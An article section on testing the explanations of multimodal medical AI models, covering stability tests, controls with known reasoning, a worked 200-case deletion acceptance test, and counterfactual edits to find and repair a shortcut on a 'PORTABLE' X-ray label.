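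Agarwal illustrates the problem with a photograph of a white dog next to a bicycle. A small change to the image left the model's caption the same but reordered the concepts that were supposed to explain the caption, so that "memes" ranked above "puppy" and "labrador".

A map that is the same for every patient passes the stability test, and so could a map of an X-ray that the model ignores. But an accurate map can fail it. In the earlier model $f=\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, let $x_2=0.5$ and raise $x_1$ from 0.499 to 0.501. The gradient for $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0, and both values are correct. The constant would have to be at least 500 to allow this change, and larger for inputs closer to the bend. An unstable map is a good reason to investigate, but sometimes the map is unstable because the model's behavior changes abruptly.

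### Controls with known reasoning

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) cites Agarwal's argument and offers a single explanation covering all inputs. The software hides random combinations of image regions, words and measurements, then fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. A penalty groups the surrogate's weights by input, so the fit can drop an entire input that has little effect. One test uses a model that combines chest X-rays with clinical text and vital signs.

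Like MM-SHAP, such a surrogate would show that Model A hardly uses the X-ray, but it couldn't distinguish Model B from a purely additive model. Unlike Agarwal, Qin and colleagues measure stability by repeating the explanation of one unchanged case, so a method can score well and still give a very different explanation when the X-ray is slightly brighter.

Agarwal also worked on a test that uses models with known reasoning instead of the three formulas. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same design to answer questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" One model's training images had extra red squares in the wrong places, so it had to learn to check positions. The other's had none, so it could just count the red squares. On images with extra squares, the second model's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%.

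The *MultiViz* heat maps placed about 44% of their total score on the relevant objects for both models. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal which model takes the shortcut. They also fault EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to cross-modal interaction, but that criticism is weaker. Counting red squares requires both the question, which specifies what to count, and the image, which contains the squares, so EMAP should find an interaction. *GridVQA-X* also describes EMAP as a search for the smallest change that alters an answer, which isn't the method Hessel and Lee proposed. Before using such controls, an auditor therefore has to work out what a correct explanation of each model would be.

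A hospital can create a control with a short program that replaces every X-ray with a blank image just before it reaches the model, while the explanation software still receives the patient's X-ray. An explanation of this system should show no reliance on the X-ray, so a display that still shows a red patch on the lungs fails the test.

### What should come with each picture

Each picture should come with enough information for another auditor to reproduce it and judge how far to trust it.

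| | Heat map | t-SNE plot | Surrogate tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it explains | The word or answer margin | The layer and the patients | The answers it imitates |
| Settings | Method, layer, baseline and colour scale | Perplexity, seeds and preprocessing | Features, depth and training cases |
| Control that should fail | A map from another patient | Embeddings with each dimension shuffled | A tree with one leaf |
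| Control that should pass | A map of a model known to use a stamped mark | Artificial data with well-separated groups | A tree fitted to a model that is itself a small tree |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the deletion test | How often the clusters reappear | Interval for fidelity, and how often the splits recur |

All these results should come from data like the hospital's own and be reported separately for each scanner and patient group. A stamped mark is an easy test because it is small and distinct. A method that can't find the mark is unlikely to find a faint shadow, but finding the mark doesn't show that it can find the shadow.

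### An acceptance test on 200 cases

Suppose the auditor takes one case from each of 200 patients and deletes the region that the heat map highlights. The model's answer changes in 60 cases, or 30%. Deleting a random region of the same size changes 16 answers, or 8%. The difference is 22 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95% interval would be

$$0.22\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{200}+\frac{0.08\times0.92}{200}}=0.22\pm0.074,$$

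or about 15 to 29 points.

Both results come from the same 200 patients, so the auditor should use a paired calculation, which depends on how many answers changed both times. The interval is 16 to 28 points if all 16 answers that changed under random deletion also changed under highlighted deletion, and 14 to 30 if none of them did. Pairing makes little difference here, but it could matter if the two results were closer.

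If the hospital had required a lower limit of at least 10 points, the map would pass. The hospital could then say that, for this version of the model and patients like those in the test, deleting the highlighted regions in this way affects the model's answers more, on average, than deleting random regions.

The result doesn't guarantee that the map is right for any one patient, because 140 of the 200 answers stayed the same when the auditor deleted the highlighted region. The map may have been wrong in some of these cases, while in others the evidence may also have appeared elsewhere in the X-ray or in the note. Even some of the 60 answers that changed probably did so because the deletion disturbed the model, as deleting random regions may also have done.

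An average can also hide a complete failure. Suppose each of two scanners imaged half of the patients. Deleting the highlighted regions changed 52% of answers on one scanner but only 8% on the other, while deleting random regions changed 8% on both. The overall figures would still be 30% and 8%, although the map was no better than chance on the second scanner.

The choice of control matters just as much. If the auditor deletes the region highlighted for a different patient and this changes 26% of answers, the map's advantage is only 4 points, with an interval of about −5 to 13 assuming independent samples, so the map would fail the hospital's 10-point requirement.

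### From a picture to a repair

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write in *Position* that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. For error analysis, a picture is useful if it leads to an experiment. Suppose the heat maps for many false reports of pneumonia highlight the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the X-ray. The developer hypothesizes that this label makes the model more likely to report pneumonia, perhaps because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed.

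To test whether the label affects the prediction, the developer erases it from X-rays that have it and adds it to X-rays that don't, keeping the note and the rest of the image the same. If the label matters as suspected, the predicted probability of pneumonia should fall in the first group and rise in the second.

The act of editing an image can change a model's answer, so the developer also needs a control edit that leaves the content alone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports such a control for Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM, on 500 photographs. Researchers used an AI image editor either to remove an object or to reproduce the picture without changes. When the model answered before explaining itself, removing the object changed 9.4% of its answers, while reproducing the picture changed 3.6%. When the model reasoned first,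 the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the control, a developer would have attributed too many of the changes to the missing object.

A person also needs to check edits of this kind. In the same study, only 35.5% and 41.1% of the candidate pairs in two datasets passed the automatic filters. The researchers then checked 141 examples by hand and found the edit and its description correct in 87.9%. An auditor shouldn't draw a conclusion from one edited X-ray, particularly if the editor had to invent healthy lung tissue.

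An unchanged answer doesn't always refute the hypothesis or show that the explanation was wrong. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car from its headlights, tyres and windscreen. After an editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct, but the explanation should no longer mention headlights. They therefore test whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited image. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models they tested, scored 0.60 out of 1. They point out that passing means only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

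If the edits confirm that the label matters, the developer can retrain the model on images without it, or on images where it appears equally often with and without pneumonia. A hospital using a closed model can crop the label out before sending the X-ray. Either fix has to work on cases that weren't used to find or fix the problem.

In their own training experiment, Ding and colleagues used 48 driving scenes with questions about how many axles a vehicle had. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 69.0% correctly on the original images but only 34.5% on the edited ones. (Neither percentage is a whole number of cases out of 48, so it is unclear how many they counted.) After they trained the model on such examples, its attention looked more concentrated on the axles. They didn't measure whether its explanations had become more consistent on new images, which they say needs a larger study.

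For the pneumonia model, the developer could add the label to 100 new X-rays that the repaired model classifies as healthy. Even if none of the answers changes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The developer should also measure accuracy on ordinary X-rays from each scanner, because the repair may have made the model worse elsewhere. The old heat maps no longer count as evidence, because they were made for a model that the hospital has stopped using.

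The model may also have replaced one shortcut with another, such as a different clue to which hospital took the X-ray. The retest should therefore include X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.
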